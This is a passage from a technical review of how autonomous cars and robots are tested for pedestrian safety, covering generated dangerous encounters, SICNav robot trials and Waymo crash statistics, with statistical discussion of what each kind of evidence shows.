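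Wang and colleagues adapted their overall score from NAVSIM, a non-reactive driving benchmark, although the pedestrians in their simulations react. Success counts for 80 percent of the score, speed for 10 and smoothness for 10. Their results for the simple car model fit a speed component that rises in proportion to speed and reaches its maximum at 15 m/s. On that scale, one additional failure per 100 crossings lowers the score as much as driving 1.2 m/s slower, so a designer should look at the failures separately.

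### Generating dangerous encounters

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few near misses, and the pedestrians in most simulators follow rules too simple to produce convincing evasive behaviour. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) try to generate encounters that are both dangerous and realistic. They start from 336 real encounters, filmed by drone at urban intersections, in which a vehicle and a pedestrian were less than five seconds from colliding along their curved paths. Two networks, one for the driver and one for the pedestrian, learn to reproduce how people avoided each other. The networks then continue learning in the CARLA simulator, where they take over from its autopilot whenever a collision is less than five seconds away. The result is a public dataset of 198,157 encounters in eight crossing scenarios.

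Pu and colleagues checked whether the generated behaviour was realistic. The model reproduced evasive paths with an average position error of 7 cm. The severity of the generated conflicts and people's responses to them were distributed as in real data, and participants in a Turing test could not tell generated behaviour from real behaviour. The team also compared its dataset with Argoverse 2 and TGSIM, two collections of real traffic data. As in real traffic, the generated pedestrians yielded more often when the vehicle was closer or faster.

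These checks support the model's common reactions better than its rare ones. By the 3/n rule, a reaction that occurs in just under 0.9 percent of dangerous encounters has a 5 percent chance of being absent from all 336 recordings. If it is absent, generating 198,157 more encounters does not add it. The model also assumes that both parties want to avoid a collision and can see each other's position and speed, so it does not cover someone who never notices the car. It does not represent where a pedestrian is looking, because drone footage does not reliably show even which way a person's body faces.

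Even so, these pedestrians respond to the vehicle in front of them, so a designer could use them to test an MPC car in a way that replay does not allow. Concentrating on dangerous encounters also reduces the number of runs needed. If a dangerous encounter occurs once in 1,000 crossings and the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of those encounters, the failure rate from such encounters is below one in a million per crossing. Showing this takes about 3,000 dangerous runs instead of three million ordinary ones. This works only if the designer knows how often dangerous encounters occur around this particular car, which can change with the car's policy, and if the remaining crossings are safe.

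### Robots among real people

Samavi and colleagues also tried SICNav-Diffusion on a 20 kg wheeled robot. In a 5 by 9 m room, the robot and one to three people crossed to opposite sides so that their paths met in the middle. The team made 240 runs, 60 with each of four predictors inside the same planner, and measured everyone's position with motion capture. With two or three people, the new predictor gave the shortest travel times and the smallest detours.

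The experiment also showed that a controller can change people's behaviour. The simplest predictor assumed that people would keep walking in their current direction. With it, the robot spent the least time within 0.45 m of anyone, but this was because people went out of their way to avoid the robot. In one run, a participant veered slightly off course. The robot predicted that the participant would keep veering and turned into the space this would free, which made the participant veer further. With the new predictor, the robot predicted that a participant in a similar position would return to the direct path, and it left room for that. The new predictor led to the best navigation even though it was not consistently more accurate than the other learned ones. Accuracy on recorded paths is therefore an unreliable guide to how a controller will perform among people.

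Outdoors, the robot used only its own sensors. It covered 8.86 km in 2 hours and 26 minutes, over 21 scenarios with up to eight pedestrians at a time. It drove itself 99.03 percent of the time, and an operator controlled it for the remaining time, about a minute and a half.

An earlier version without the neural predictor had more trouble. In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) report that operators took control 49 times over 6.73 km on and around a Munich campus, or about once every 137 m. More than half of these takeovers happened on sidewalks next to roads. The team attributes this mainly to the robot failing to detect downward steps, so it sometimes tried to drive off the kerb, which no margin around pedestrians would have prevented. To plan in time, the controller modelled the reactions of only the two people it was likely to hit soonest and treated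 everyone else as a fixed obstacle. In 200 simulated scenarios, the differences between planners shrank once the noise in the measured positions and speeds exceeded a fairly low level. This matters for Wang and colleagues' results, which assume perfect measurements.

The hardware tests by Derajić and colleagues were demonstrations. On a delivery robot, the barrier function briefly fell below zero, meaning the robot had left the set of states defined as safe, but a small added buffer prevented a collision. In a second test, a small drone avoided five others flying between fixed points, but crashed when using two competing methods. The team states that its construction does not by itself certify safety when the model or the sensors are wrong.

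None of these robots used a conformal margin, so their trials provide no evidence about coverage. A trial that did use one could measure coverage without any collisions, and with far fewer encounters than a collision rate requires. For example, a trial with a coverage target of 85 percent could check only one forecast in each of 200 real encounters, since errors within an encounter are related. If coverage met the target, about 170 people should stay within the margin, with a standard deviation of five. If reactions to the car had lowered coverage to 75 percent, the count would be around 150, four standard deviations below the expected 170. The trial would need a safety driver or a slow, light robot.

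### Driverless taxis

The largest trial among real people is the commercial service run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same areas. By that measure, it had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer) and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury, and larger reductions for pedestrians and cyclists. For the 220 million miles up to March, Quartz (2026) reports 93 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes.

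The first figures imply about 58 serious crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. Three is a small number, but even the 95 percent upper limit on the expected count, 7.8, is about 87 percent below the human figure.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar conclusion with less data. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles of Waymo driving, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions by city as 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco.

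This is strong evidence, which no simulation could have provided, that a driverless car can operate among people who react to it, without freezing and with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause. But the statistics describe a whole service, including its sensors, software and vehicles and the company's decisions about where and when to run them, so the low crash rate cannot be credited to any one component. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so a low crash rate there does not show that they would be as safe in an unmapped town.

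Crash statistics also do not test the theorems about margins, because they do not show how often a pedestrian left a predicted region or whether the planner always had a safe plan. A car can have few crashes with invalid margins if it brakes well and keeps its distance. Valid 15 percent margins could still leave a car far too dangerous for a street.

The record also depends on the software that produced it. When a company changes its driving policy, people may react differently, so the earlier miles are weaker evidence of the new version's safety. At the human rate of 58 serious crashes in 271 million miles, the new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show from its own record alone, with 95 percent confidence, that it was safer than human drivers.
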